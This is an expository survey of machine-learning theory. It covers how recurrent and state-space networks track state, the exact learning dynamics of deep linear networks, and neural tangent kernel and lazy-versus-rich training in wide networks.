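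The eigenvalues show how long the total lasts. The slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 words and the next two about 100, while the average review is about 175 words long. At the end of such a review, the slowest mode keeps 84% of the first word's contribution and the next two each keep 17%. In the linear approximation, a word's effect on the state after k more words is J_recᵏ J_inp x, where x is the word's input vector and J_rec and J_inp are the Jacobians with respect to the state and the input. The projection of this effect on the slowest mode was large and positive for positive words, large and negative for negative words, and near zero for neutral ones.

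So the network mostly counts positive and negative words. The accuracy figures are consistent with this. A classifier given only which words occur, not their order, scored 93.4% on Yelp, against 95.1% for the LSTM. On the IMDB film reviews, it was more accurate than all four recurrent networks. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes the extension to N categories, where the line becomes an (N − 1)-dimensional simplex, such as a triangle for three categories.

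When Maheswaranathan and colleagues linearised the LSTM around the nearest fixed point and started from its true state at each step, the predicted next state was off by about 10%. When they ran the linear system for many steps without correcting it, its path drifted away from the LSTM's, and it classified reviews much less accurately. An eigenvalue near 1 probably makes the drift worse, because errors along the line last as long as the evidence does. The task did not need the nonlinearity, since a linear model trained directly on the reviews came within about 3% of the LSTM's accuracy.

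A linear system also fails to capture negation. It adds up the effects of separate words, so "not" cannot reverse the effect of "bad". *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) studied an artificial task in which "extremely" strengthens the next word and "not" reverses the next four. The trained network again had a line attractor, with an eigenvalue very close to 1. Linearising near the states that follow these two words also revealed faster modes, whose decay matched how long each modifier stayed active. These linearisations could describe how a modifier wears off, but to see the modifier's effect on other words, one must compare linearisations from different parts of the state space.

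### Recurrences that really are linear

State-space models are recurrent networks with no activation function inside the recurrence. The nonlinear steps come between layers, so unrolling a layer is exact. In S4, an early model of this type, A and B are the same at every step. The layer is then a convolution, and its filter (B, AB, A²B and so on) is as long as the sequence.

The main reason to remove the nonlinearity is speed. Two successive linear updates combine into one, just as stacked affine layers do, and the combined updates can be merged in the same way. A computer can merge many pairs at once, so it can combine 1,024 steps in ten rounds. With a tanh between updates, it has to compute the steps one after another.

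Mamba, a later state-space model, computes its matrices from the current input:

h(t) = A(x(t)) h(t−1) + B(x(t)) x(t).

The entry that links an early input to a late state is now a product of different matrices instead of a power of a single matrix. Suppose the state is a single number and the multipliers at steps 2 and 3 are both 0.9. Then 81% of the first token's contribution is left after step 3. If a different third token has a multiplier of 0.1, only 9% is left. The unrolled matrix is therefore exact only for the sequence that produced it. The eigenvalue rule for S4 has no equivalent that holds for all texts, because how long a token's influence lasts depends on the text.

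### Limits on state tracking

Suppose five cups swap places two at a time, and the task is to work out where each cup ends up, which depends on the order of the swaps. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) proves that, if a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, S4 and Mamba with a fixed number of layers cannot do this for sequences of arbitrary length, even though a recurrence seems well suited to following a situation as it changes.

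The conjecture is that the problem classes TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve if their gates can count how many inputs are on. NC¹ allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length, and the cup problem is among its hardest problems. Merrill and colleagues show that everything S4 and Mamba compute is in TC⁰. In S4 the unrolled entries are powers of one matrix, and in Mamba they are products of diagonal matrices, which reduce to separate products of ordinary numbers. Shallow circuits can compute both, but if the conjecture is true, they cannot compute long products of general matrices. Earlier work had placed transformers in TC⁰ as well. The open-problem page *TC0 wires*, last checked in August 2026, still lists the separation as unproved.

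Experiments matched the prediction. Merrill and colleagues trained models on three problems with 60 possible states each and recorded how many layers each model needed to reach 90% accuracy. An ordinary recurrent network needed one layer at every length tested. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers for longer sequences, both on the even permutations of five objects and on a simpler problem in which order also matters. The simpler problem is in TC⁰, so the theorem does not explain this difficulty. Either these models cannot represent a solution, or training fails to find one.

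Merrill and colleagues also give two remedies. The first puts a nonlinearity back into the recurrence, which then can't be computed in parallel. The second lets each input select a full matrix, so that the matrix for "swap cups 1 and 3" can perform that swap. A one-layer model of this second type learned all three problems. It is still linear in its state, so linearity alone was not the obstacle.

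### Negative eigenvalues and reflections

Much of the later work concerns which matrices a model can select. For example, a model can track parity (whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones) with a single number, multiplying it by −1 for each one and by 1 for each zero. Mamba's multipliers are exponentials of real numbers, so they are always positive and can shrink the state but never flip its sign. A fixed multiplier of −1 does not help either, because it flips the sign at every step whatever the input. *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) concludes that input dependence and negative multipliers have to occur together.

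DeltaNet, the recurrence that *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) studies, uses the matrix I − βkkᵀ, where I is the identity and the input determines the number β and the unit vector k. One eigenvalue is 1 − β and the rest are 1. With k = (1, −1)/√2, the choices β = 1 and β = 2 give

```
 β = 1             β = 2
 0.5  0.5          0   1
 0.5  0.5          1   0
```

The matrix for β = 1 averages two entries of the state, which erases the difference between them, while the matrix for β = 2 swaps them. Allowing β to range up to 2 instead of 1 therefore makes swaps possible and adds almost no computation. A similar change to the decay factor in *MesaNet* (2025), another linear recurrence, raised its accuracy on parity to 100%.

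Counting modulo three requires a matrix with complex eigenvalues, so a sign change is not enough. The update must return the state to its start after three applications but not after one, and the only real number whose cube is 1 is 1 itself. A rotation by 120 degrees has complex eigenvalues, but a single DeltaNet matrix is symmetric, so its eigenvalues are all real. Two such matrices can each swap a pair of entries, and swapping entries 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 rotates three entries in a cycle. DeltaProduct, a generalisation of DeltaNet, applies several such updates per token. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) reports that Grazzi and colleagues proved that positive eigenvalues rule out parity at finite precision, and that products of these matrices are enough for any regular language, meaning any task that a machine with finitely many states can perform.

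Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, tested a gated version of DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues. It tracked swaps almost perfectly over lengths at which a transformer's accuracy collapsed. It did worse than the transformer at looking up one bit in a long list, because its fixed-size state can hold only a limited amount of information. A hybrid of the two architectures did well at both tasks, and at a combined task on which each architecture alone failed.

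They then trained a hybrid language model with 7 billion parameters. It matched the accuracy of a comparable transformer on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, with 49% fewer training tokens. This gain is hard to attribute to state tracking. Code was the theory's motivating example, but the hybrid scored lower than the transformer on code after the main phase of training (17.1 against 19.6) and moved slightly ahead only after a later phase. Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear, two other large hybrids, use the same kind of layer but without negative eigenvalues.

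Training may also fail to find a solution that the network can represent. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) trained several linear recurrences on sequences of 128 permutations and tested them on sequences of 512. Mamba-3, which uses rotations that depend on the input, reached 29.1% accuracy for three objects (guessing gives 16.7%) and 1.0% for five (guessing gives 0.8%). Accuracy on five objects was low for every model in the comparison, including those with negative eigenvalues. *M²RNN* (2026) uses the older remedy of putting a nonlinearity back into the recurrence, so the network can no longer be unrolled exactly.

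## What survives when every activation function is removed?

Linear recurrences sometimes fail to learn permutation tasks that they can represent, so knowing what a network can compute is not enough to predict what it will learn. Deep linear networks are useful for studying learning. They can compute only what a single linear layer can, but their training is nonlinear because gradient descent adjusts each matrix separately, and the effect of changing one matrix depends on all the others.

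*Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (Cohen and Razin, 2024) gives a short proof that the training loss is not convex (bowl-shaped). When every weight is zero, changing one layer has no effect because the other layers still multiply the signal by zero, so the gradient is zero. A convex function has zero gradient only at its minimum, but a network that always outputs zero is rarely the best fit to the data. Training from small weights therefore starts near a saddle point, where the loss is flat but can still fall.

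### One target and two weights

Take a network with two weights, a and b, whose output is abx. Suppose the correct output is sx, and the inputs have a mean square of 1. The loss is ½(s − ab)², and gradient descent in very small steps gives

da/dt = b(s − ab),  db/dt = a(s − ab).

Each weight changes at a speed proportional to the other. The difference a² − b² never changes, so weights that start equal stay equal. Writing u for the product ab, we get du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u). Since a² and b² both equal u, this becomes

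du/dt = 2u(s − u).

The solution, starting from u₀, is

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1) e^(−2st)).

The product grows slowly while it is small, then rises quickly and levels off at s. It reaches half of s at time ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s). From u₀ = 0.001, a target of strength 3 is half learned at time 1.33 and a target of strength 1 at time 3.45. By contrast, a single weight w follows dw/dt = s − w and reaches half of s at time 0.69, whatever the strength of the target.

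For L layers with equal weights, the general result that Cohen and Razin prove reduces to du/dt = L u^(2 − 2/L) (s − u). Extra layers slow down small products more than large ones, which widens the gap between strong and weak targets:

| Layers | Strength 3 half learned | Strength 1 half learned | Progress on the weaker target when the stronger is half learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50% |
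| 2 | 1.33 | 3.45 | 1.4% |
| 3 | 3.14 | 9.14 | 0.3% |

All three rows start from a product of 0.001. If a two-layer network has to learn both targets and starts from 10⁻⁶, its loss falls from 5 to 0.5 by time 3.3, is still above 0.4 at time 5.8, and then drops towards zero. The loss curve has long plateaus and sudden drops even though the network computes only a linear function.

### From single weights to matrices

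Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, showed that the same equation describes networks of full matrices under three assumptions. The first is that the inputs are whitened (uncorrelated, with equal variance). The correlation matrix between inputs and correct outputs then contains everything the network can learn. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into modes, each of which pairs one input direction with one output direction and has a strength s. The other two assumptions are that the initial weights are small and that they line up with these directions. Each mode then follows its own copy of the equation, without affecting the others.

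Alignment matters least in practice. According to *A Generalization Bound for Nearly-Linear Networks* (Golikov, 2024), the formula is also accurate for random initial weights if they are small enough, although Li and colleagues have proved this only for the strongest mode. This is partly because W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ stays constant for each pair of neighbouring layers, as Cohen and Razin show, which is a matrix version of the rule that a² − b² never changes. If the weights start near zero, this difference is tiny and soon becomes negligible compared with the growing weights. The two layers then have nearly the same singular values, and the first layer's output directions match the second layer's input directions.

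The assumption that inputs are whitened is harder to drop. If the inputs are uncorrelated but have different variances, the speed at which each mode is learned depends on its target strength s times the variance of its input. A target of strength 1 on an input with variance 4 is then learned before a target of strength 3 on an input with variance 1. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) shows that an exact solution still exists provided that the input directions of the modes are also the directions along which the inputs are uncorrelated. It also finds that adding bias terms substantially changes the early phase of learning. For general correlated inputs, *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (2026) describes closed-form solutions as intractable and instead studies inputs with a simplified "spiked" correlation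 structure, which reduces the problem to two variables.

The learning dynamics of a deep linear network can sometimes be solved exactly even when its initial weights are large. In *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge*, Braun, Dominé and colleagues derive an exact solution for networks whose initial weights already contain knowledge, for example from an earlier task.

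### Plateaus in nonlinear networks

Saxe and colleagues found similar plateaus and rapid transitions in simulations of nonlinear networks. We would expect this early in training for activation functions such as tanh. Small weights keep the input to each unit near zero, where tanh is almost linear, so the network initially behaves much like a deep linear network. This argument does not work for ReLU, which has a kink at zero and so stays nonlinear however small the weights are.

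Kalimeris and colleagues found evidence of a similar order of learning in nonlinear networks. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports their finding that a linear classifier can account for such a network's early gains, and that the network learns more complex functions later. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) propose that this happens in fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks because training moves from one saddle point to another, reaching solutions that need more and more hidden units, convolution filters or attention heads. In a linear network, the rank of the solution increases.

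*Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) notes that formal results on saddle-to-saddle training cover linear networks and, for particular datasets, two-layer nonlinear networks. At the time, nobody had proved that deeper nonlinear networks pass from saddle to saddle throughout training.

### Low rank and depth

If training stops on the plateau between two modes, the network's matrix is close to rank one even though the target has rank two. Cohen and Razin trace this bias towards low rank to a kind of momentum, in which multiplying layers together speeds up movement in directions the network has already taken. More layers strengthen the effect, as the table shows. Simon and colleagues add that penalties on large weights and noise from training on small batches strengthen it. One hypothesis is that the bias helps networks generalise, because the strong modes tend to carry signal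 and the weak ones noise.

*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) studies how training leaves the saddle at zero. It proves that the later layers are close to rank one along the direction in weight space in which the loss falls fastest. The ReLUs in those layers also have little effect, so that part of the network is nearly linear. The guaranteed gap between the first and second singular values grows only with the fourth root of the layer's depth, so a layer has to be 16 times deeper for the guaranteed gap to double.

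The proof therefore probably has little bearing on a network with only a few layers, but an experiment gives more direct evidence. Bantzis and colleagues trained a six-layer ReLU network on MNIST's handwritten digits, starting from small weights. After the first plateau, one singular value dominated in every layer, most clearly in layers 4 to 6. A second large singular value appeared near the end of training. The plateaus were less distinct in a four-layer network. Smaller initial weights are enough to lengthen the plateaus in a linear network, but a ReLU network may also need more depth.

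Bantzis and colleagues also found a case where the ReLU network does not start with rank one. They placed eight points evenly around a circle and gave neighbouring points opposite labels. A three-layer ReLU network escapes the saddle at a speed of at most 0.414 if all its layers have rank one, but at 0.5 if the first layer has rank two. Wider networks were more likely to take the faster route. A deep linear network could not learn this task because the alternating labels are uncorrelated with the points' coordinates.

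A bias toward low rank may also explain neural collapse, which researchers observe late in the training of image classifiers. The feature vectors in the last hidden layer cluster tightly around one average per class, and these averages spread out evenly. With ten classes, the features use only about ten directions, even if the layer is much wider. In *Position*, Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) sketch a derivation from a model with two matrices, one for the features and one for the final classifier. The product of the matrices has to match the labels, whose rank equals the number of classes. If the matrices start small, they stay balanced, so both end up with that rank. The derivation assumes that the earlier layers can produce whatever features the model requires, which real networks can do only because of their activation functions.

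### The effect of initial scale

Suppose a = 10, b = 0 and s = 1. The product starts at zero, but du/dt is now about 100(1 − u), so there is no plateau. When training ends, b is about 0.1 and a has moved by only 0.0005. In effect, training has changed one layer and left the other fixed. Researchers call this lazy training, in contrast to the rich training that small, balanced weights produce.

Nam and colleagues use this difference to explain grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but performs well on new data only much later. In this explanation, the network starts with weights too large relative to its target, fits the data lazily, and only later learns useful features. If this is right, making the initial output smaller should remove the delay. They report that Kumar and colleagues found this in both a two-layer network trained on MNIST and a one-layer transformer trained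 on modular addition. This is some of the best evidence for the linear model because the intervention was tested on networks that kept their activation functions.

### The case for studying linear models first

Nam and colleagues argue that researchers should prioritise the study of how layers interact over the study of activation functions "until its limits are fully explored". Their central idea is that the size of each layer sets how fast the others learn. They expect this to hold in nonlinear networks too, because it follows from multiplying layers together. They use it to explain neural collapse, grokking and the sudden appearance of new abilities.

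The last of these has the most detailed test. The network had to learn many parity tasks, each of which asks whether a particular few bits of the input contain an odd number of ones. Some tasks were much more common in the training data than others. Nam and colleagues describe a model of the form

f(x) = Σₖ aₖ bₖ gₖ(x),

where gₖ(x) is the answer to the k-th parity task. Each product aₖbₖ follows the equation for a single mode, so the model learns the common tasks first. After calibration on the first task alone, it accurately predicted when a two-layer ReLU network would learn the others as training time, data or network size increased.

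The ReLU network had to learn the parity functions, whereas the model is given them from the start. The model's success is therefore good evidence that the interaction between layers governs when a network learns each skill, but it does not explain how a network constructs a skill. Nam and colleagues call such models "layerwise linear" because they are linear in the weights of each layer. The functions gₖ, however, are far from linear in the input.

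Networks without activation functions are less capable, and some phenomena may need activation functions to explain them. It still makes sense to start with the linear model, because if it reproduces a phenomenon, activation functions are not necessary for that phenomenon. But this does not prove that a real network produces the phenomenon in the same way, and the linear model cannot answer some questions at all.

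### What a deep linear network cannot learn

The simplest parity task is XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. For any affine function,

f(0,0) + f(1,1) = f(0,1) + f(1,0),

but for XOR the left side is 0 and the right side is 2. The best affine fit outputs 0.5 for every input. Writing the bits and labels as −1 and 1 makes it clear what happens in training: each input has zero correlation with the label, so every mode has strength zero and there is nothing for a deep linear network to learn. Two ReLU units are enough to solve the task, since XOR equals ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

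Deep linear networks also cannot show how depth expands the range of functions a network can compute. The ReLU layer f(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the interval from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 over the second half. Applying it twice gives two peaks, and applying it ten times gives 512 peaks made of 1,024 straight pieces, using 20 ReLU units. A network with one hidden layer would need at least 1,023 units to compute the same function, because each unit adds at most one bend.

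In a deep linear network, a given change to the input has the same effect on the output whatever the original input was. The network can learn new features during training, but it cannot use a feature for some inputs and ignore it for others. A ReLU network can do this because different inputs activate different units. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) tries to preserve the solvable equations by building its theory of ReLU networks from linear modules. Such a theory still has to account for how the activation functions assign inputs to modules.

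### Small departures from linearity

Another approach is to start with a linear network and add a little nonlinearity. Golikov does this with leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 1 − ε. Setting ε = 0 gives a linear network, and ε = 1 gives an ordinary ReLU network. If ε is small, one can train the linear network and put its weights into the nonlinear one. The result approximates the network that direct training would have produced, with an error proportional to ε. Adding a linear correction, fitted to the training data, reduces the error to order ε².

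Golikov uses this approximation to bound how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. With whitened inputs and a fixed starting point, the trained linear weights depend on only as many numbers as the input has entries, however wide the network is, so the bound can be calculated before training. Golikov believes this was not possible with any earlier useful bound for neural networks.

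The bound is useful only under very restrictive conditions. Golikov tested it on a two-layer network that separated the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with the images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. The bound guaranteed a lower error rate than random guessing only when the activation function kept negative inputs to at least 99% of their size. One term of the bound also grows with the number of pixels. For 60,000 training images, this term is about 0.13 with 49 pixels but about 0.54 with the full 784, which already exceeds the 0.5 error rate of random guessing. The bound worsens considerably with depth and eventually becomes useless as training continues.

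To see how much of this came from loose estimates, Golikov trained the linear network alongside the nonlinear one and measured the difference between them. With this measured difference, the approximation remained informative up to ε = 0.4, though only for part of training. At first, the nonlinear network's classification error fell to that of the best linear classifier while its loss barely moved. The loss then fell to the linear level too, and both stayed there for a while. Finally, both fell below that level as the network began to use its nonlinearity, and the approximation then failed.

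Golikov's measurements show that the two networks do not follow the same path until then. If their weights had matched, the approximation would have been as good without the correction as with it, but it was clearly worse without it. More fundamentally, the method can show that a nonlinear network does not perform much worse than its nearly linear approximation, but not that the nonlinear network performs better. The method also does not apply to transformers, because attention remains nonlinear even without activation functions.

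## Why can a very wide network train like a linear model?

A linearised network is the first-order expansion of a network in its weights. It can learn nonlinear functions of its input, yet its training is as easy to solve as linear regression. Under some conditions, the original network follows almost the same path as its linearised version throughout training. The best-known way to achieve this is to make the layers very wide, but width alone is not enough.

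### From weight changes to output changes

Take a network with one output, f(x), and training examples with inputs xᵢ and labels yᵢ. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors. Gradient descent in very small steps moves the weights θ at the rate

dθ/dt = −Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ),

where ∇f(xᵢ) is the gradient of the output at xᵢ with respect to the weights. Each example pushes the weights along its own gradient, in proportion to its error. By the chain rule, the output at any input x then changes at the rate ∇f(x) · dθ/dt. Substituting the first equation gives

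df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ),  with K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) named K the neural tangent kernel. Correcting the error on example i also changes the output at x a lot if K(x, xᵢ) is large, and not at all if it is zero.

The equation holds for any differentiable network. It is hard to solve in general because K depends on the weights and so changes during training. In a linearised network the gradients are constant, so K is constant too.

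For a concrete kernel, consider a two-layer ReLU network with N hidden units,

f(x) = (1/√N) Σⱼ aⱼ ReLU(wⱼ · x),

whose weights all start as independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. As N grows, the starting kernel for two inputs of length 1 at an angle φ approaches

K = [sin φ + 2(π − φ) cos φ] / 2π.

This equals 1 for identical inputs, 0.47 for inputs 60 degrees apart and 0.16 for inputs 90 degrees apart. It is 0 for opposite inputs, because no unit is on for both x and −x.

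### Training with a fixed kernel

If K does not change, the errors on the training set follow a linear equation. Let e be the vector of errors and **K** the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs. Then de/dt = −**K**e, so e(t) = exp(−**K**t) e(0). Each eigenvector of **K** is a pattern of errors across the training set, and a pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks by the factor exp(−λt).

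If every eigenvalue is positive, all the training errors go to zero. The output at a new input x ends at

f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀ **K**⁻¹ (y − f₀).

Here f₀(x) is the output at x before training, f₀ alone is the vector of these outputs on the training set, y is the vector of labels, and k(x) lists the kernel values between x and the training inputs. The formula is kernel regression with an offset for the network's starting output. Halverson (2026) points out in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* that users of kernel regression normally choose the kernel by hand, whereas here the architecture determines it. Most of the computation goes into inverting a matrix with one row per training example, and the number of steps this takes grows as the cube of the number of examples.

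XOR, which a deep linear network cannot learn at all, shows the difference that activation functions make. Write the bits as −1 and 1 and scale the four inputs to length 1. They then lie 90 degrees apart on a circle, with labels that alternate between 1 and −1. Each row of **K** contains the values 1, 0.16, 0 and 0.16 in some order, and the eigenvalues are:

| Pattern across the four inputs | Eigenvalue | Time to halve the error |
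|---|---|---|
| The same value everywhere | 1.32 | 0.53 |
| Proportional to the first or second bit | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| XOR | 0.68 | 1.02 |

The kernel learns XOR, but more slowly than the simpler patterns. If the output starts at zero, the trained function gives 0.79 at an input 15 degrees away from one labelled 1, and 0 halfway between neighbouring training inputs.

### Why width keeps the kernel fixed

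Suppose the two-layer network has 10,000 hidden units and training has to change its output by about 1. Because of the factor 1/√N, the derivative of the output with respect to a typical weight is about 0.01. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its derivative, so all the moves push the output in the right direction. If each weight moves by about 0.01, it changes the output by about 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and 10,000 of these changes add up to about 1. The weights started at a typical size of 1, so they have changed by about 1%, and the gradients that make up the kernel have changed about as little. With a million units, the weights would change by about 0.1%.

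Width also makes the starting kernel predictable. In this network, K is an average of N independent random terms, one per hidden unit, so by the law of large numbers it converges to a fixed value as N grows. Two wide networks with different random initial weights therefore start with nearly the same kernel.

Jacot and colleagues proved that, at infinite width, the kernel of a fully connected network depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the starting weights, and that it stays constant during training. Their proof covers any fixed depth and assumes a smooth activation function. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, credits Lee and colleagues with the related result that wide networks evolve as linear models under gradient descent.

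Experiments show networks approaching the limit described in the proofs as their width increases. Jacot and colleagues trained four-layer ReLU networks for 200 steps. The kernel grew noticeably when the width was 500 but barely changed when it was 10,000. A growing kernel has the same effect as a rising learning rate, which may explain why narrower networks learned faster in another of their experiments.

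The layers must also be much wider than the network is deep. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) describes earlier results in which the kernel remains highly random if depth is large relative to width. Even at infinite width, extra layers make the kernel of a ReLU network less informative. If we rescale the kernel so that its value is 1 for any input paired with itself, its value for two different inputs tends to ¼ as depth increases, almost regardless of the angle between them. A new input then looks equally similar to every training example. The paper shows that the predictions can remain useful if training stops early and depth grows slowly enough with the amount of data.

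### The scale of the output

A network with a single weight can also train almost linearly. Take

f = a(w² − 1),

with w starting at 1 and a target output of 1. The output starts at 0, and the kernel is the square of the derivative 2aw, or 4a²w². Training ends when w² = 1 + 1/a. The linearised version is 2a(w − 1), which reaches the target at w = 1 + 1/(2a).

| a | Final w | Final w when linearised | Final kernel relative to start |
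|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.317 | 6 | 11 |
| 1 | 1.414 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.049 | 1.05 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.00499 | 1.005 | 1.01 |

When a = 1, the weight moves by 0.41 and the kernel doubles, whereas when a = 100, the weight moves by only 0.005 and the kernel changes by 1%. With a large multiplier, a tiny change in the weight produces the required change in output, and the curve w² is almost straight over that short distance. The learning rate has to be much smaller when a = 100 to keep training stable, because the kernel starts at 40,000 instead of 4.

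Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, 2018) showed that almost any smooth model whose output starts near zero can be made to train like a linear model by scaling up its output. If we multiply the output by a factor *a*, then over a fixed training time the weights move a distance proportional to 1/*a*, and their path differs from the linearised model's by an amount proportional to 1/*a*². Subtracting the untrained network's output from that of the network in training makes the starting output exactly zero.

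They also give a test for squared-error training that one can apply before training begins. Training is lazy, meaning that it stays close to linear, if the quantity

κ = (starting error) × (size of the second derivative) / (size of the first derivative)²

is much smaller than 1. The derivatives are those of the output with respect to the weights. The numerator measures how far the output has to move and how quickly the gradient changes along the way. For a(w² − 1), κ is 1/(2a), which gives 0.5 for a = 1 and 0.005 for a = 100. The two-weight linear network that started at 10 and 0, with a target of 1, has κ = 0.01, and its larger weight did indeed barely move. A small κ is sufficient for lazy training but not necessary.

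This test also accounts for the effect of width. For a two-layer network with N hidden units and an output factor of 1/√N, Chizat and colleagues prove that κ is at most a constant times 1/√N. As units are added, the starting error and the size of the first derivative stay about the same, but the second derivative shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, because each unit contributes to it separately and the output factor scales down each contribution.

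### What a fixed kernel explains

The loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights, so it was puzzling that gradient descent so often drives the training error to zero. But the squared loss is convex in the outputs, and a fixed kernel lets us follow the outputs directly. If the smallest eigenvalue of **K** is λ, the loss falls at least as fast as exp(−2λt). Jacot and colleagues proved that in the infinite-width limit this eigenvalue is positive for distinct inputs of length 1, if the network has a hidden layer and its activation function is not a polynomial.

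In a network of finite width, the kernel changes slightly during training, and Zhao sets out how the proofs deal with this. The errors fall quickly if the kernel's eigenvalues stay well above zero. The eigenvalues stay there if the weights move little, and the weights move little if the errors fall quickly. To avoid circular reasoning, the proofs suppose that there is a first moment when the eigenvalues fall too low. Until then the errors fall quickly, so the weights cannot have moved far enough to lower the eigenvalues that much, which means there is no such moment.

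Such proofs can require enormous widths. The argument also works for any labels, including random ones, so it cannot explain why a trained network does well on new data. To explain that, we need to know which of the many possible solutions training reaches. In a linearised network, ordinary gradient descent ends at the weights closest to the starting point among all those that fit the data. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* adds that, under conditions similar to those for convergence, the original network's outputs also stay close to the linearised ones on new inputs, so both have nearly the same test error.

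The eigenvalues also predict the order of learning. When Jacot and colleagues computed the leading patterns for 512 handwritten digits, the first was almost constant across the images, and its eigenvalue was 42 times the second. Patterns with small eigenvalues are often noisier, so stopping training early can keep a network from fitting noise. Deep linear networks also learn in stages, but their error curves have plateaus followed by sudden drops, whereas with a fixed kernel the error along every pattern decays exponentially from the start of training.

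Patterns that a kernel learns slowly also tend to need more data. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) cites a result by Cao and Gu that bounds the test error by a multiple of √(yᵀ**K**⁻¹y / n) for n training examples. Because **K** is inverted, the bound is larger when the labels lie along patterns with small eigenvalues. For the four inputs above, the bound is 21% larger for XOR than for a label equal to one of the bits. According to Simon and colleagues, later theories accurately predict the average test error of a linearised network, rather than only bounding it, for any target function, given the structure of the input data. These theories also reproduce scaling laws, in which the error falls as a power of the amount of data.

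Linearised networks, like ordinary linear regression, also show double descent, in which test error rises as a model approaches the size at which it can just fit the training data, then falls as the model grows further. In linear regression with 100 training examples and independent Gaussian features, noise in the labels adds a test error about equal to the noise variance with 50 features, 10 times the variance with 90, 11 times with 110 and 0.1 times with 1,000. When the numbers of features and examples are nearly equal, some combinations of features hardly vary in the training data, and the model needs huge weights to fit the noise along them. With many more features than examples, many solutions fit the data, and gradient descent starting from zero reaches the one with the smallest weights. The features in a linearised network are the gradients, which are correlated, but the peak has the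 same cause.

Simon and colleagues note that a fixed kernel often overestimates how much data a network needs. For example, a target might depend on only three directions in a 100-dimensional input. A network that can change its features can learn ones that depend mainly on those directions, but the two-layer kernel above depends only on the angle between inputs, so it treats all directions alike. Evidence is mixed on whether networks used in practice behave like their kernels.

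### Infinitely wide networks that learn features

Dividing the output by N instead of √N makes the hidden features change substantially during training, however wide the network is. With 10,000 hidden units, the derivative of the output with respect to a typical weight is about 0.0001. If every weight moved by 0.01, the output would change by only 10,000 × 0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.01. To change the output by 1, the weights have to move by about 1, which is as large as their starting size. The same calculation holds for a million units. The learning rate must grow in proportion to N, or training takes longer and longer as the network widens.

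Multiplying the network's output by 1/N instead of 1/√N gives the rich, or feature-learning, infinite-width limit. Chizat and colleagues' bound on κ has a second term, 1/(N × output factor). With a factor of 1/√N, this term is 1/√N and vanishes as the network widens. With a factor of 1/N, it is 1 at every width, so their argument no longer implies that training becomes lazy.

Halverson derives the equivalent rule for deeper networks from three requirements. As width grows, the hidden features must start at a finite size, and both the output and the features must change at a finite speed. If we divide the output of a standard wide network by a further factor of N^d, the features change at a finite speed only when d = ½. For any smaller d, including d = 0 in the lazy limit, they stop moving. If we also require the same learning rate to work at every width, only one way to scale the layers remains,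 known as the maximal update parameterisation, or μP. Engineers use it to preserve feature learning when they make a model larger.

Chizat and colleagues compared the two output factors by training two-layer ReLU networks to imitate a "teacher" network with three hidden units and 100-dimensional inputs. Wide networks had a high test error with a factor of 1/√N, but with 1/N the error stayed close to zero as width increased. Simon and colleagues made a similar comparison with two-dimensional inputs and a fixed width of 200, changing only a multiplier on the output. The hidden weights grew and gathered around the teacher's three directions with a multiplier of 0.1, but with a multiplier of 30 they hardly moved, even though the loss fell.

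Whether an infinitely wide network is lazy or rich depends on how its output and learning rate scale with width, so width alone does not make training linear. The rich limit is harder to analyse because the kernel changes as the network learns. For networks with one hidden layer, a partial differential equation describes how the distribution of hidden units changes during training, but it has no general closed-form solution like that of kernel regression.

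### Do lazy networks have features?

Theorists usually say that a lazy network does not learn features, because each hidden unit responds to a given input almost as it did before training. St-Arnaud and colleagues object that this argument considers only one unit at a time. If each of N units changes by about 1/√N, the vector of all their changes has a length of about √N × 1/√N = 1, however large N is. These small changes can also line up with the output weights and so have a real combined effect on the output. Jacot and colleagues already remarked in 2018 that the collective change is significant and lets the lower layers learn.

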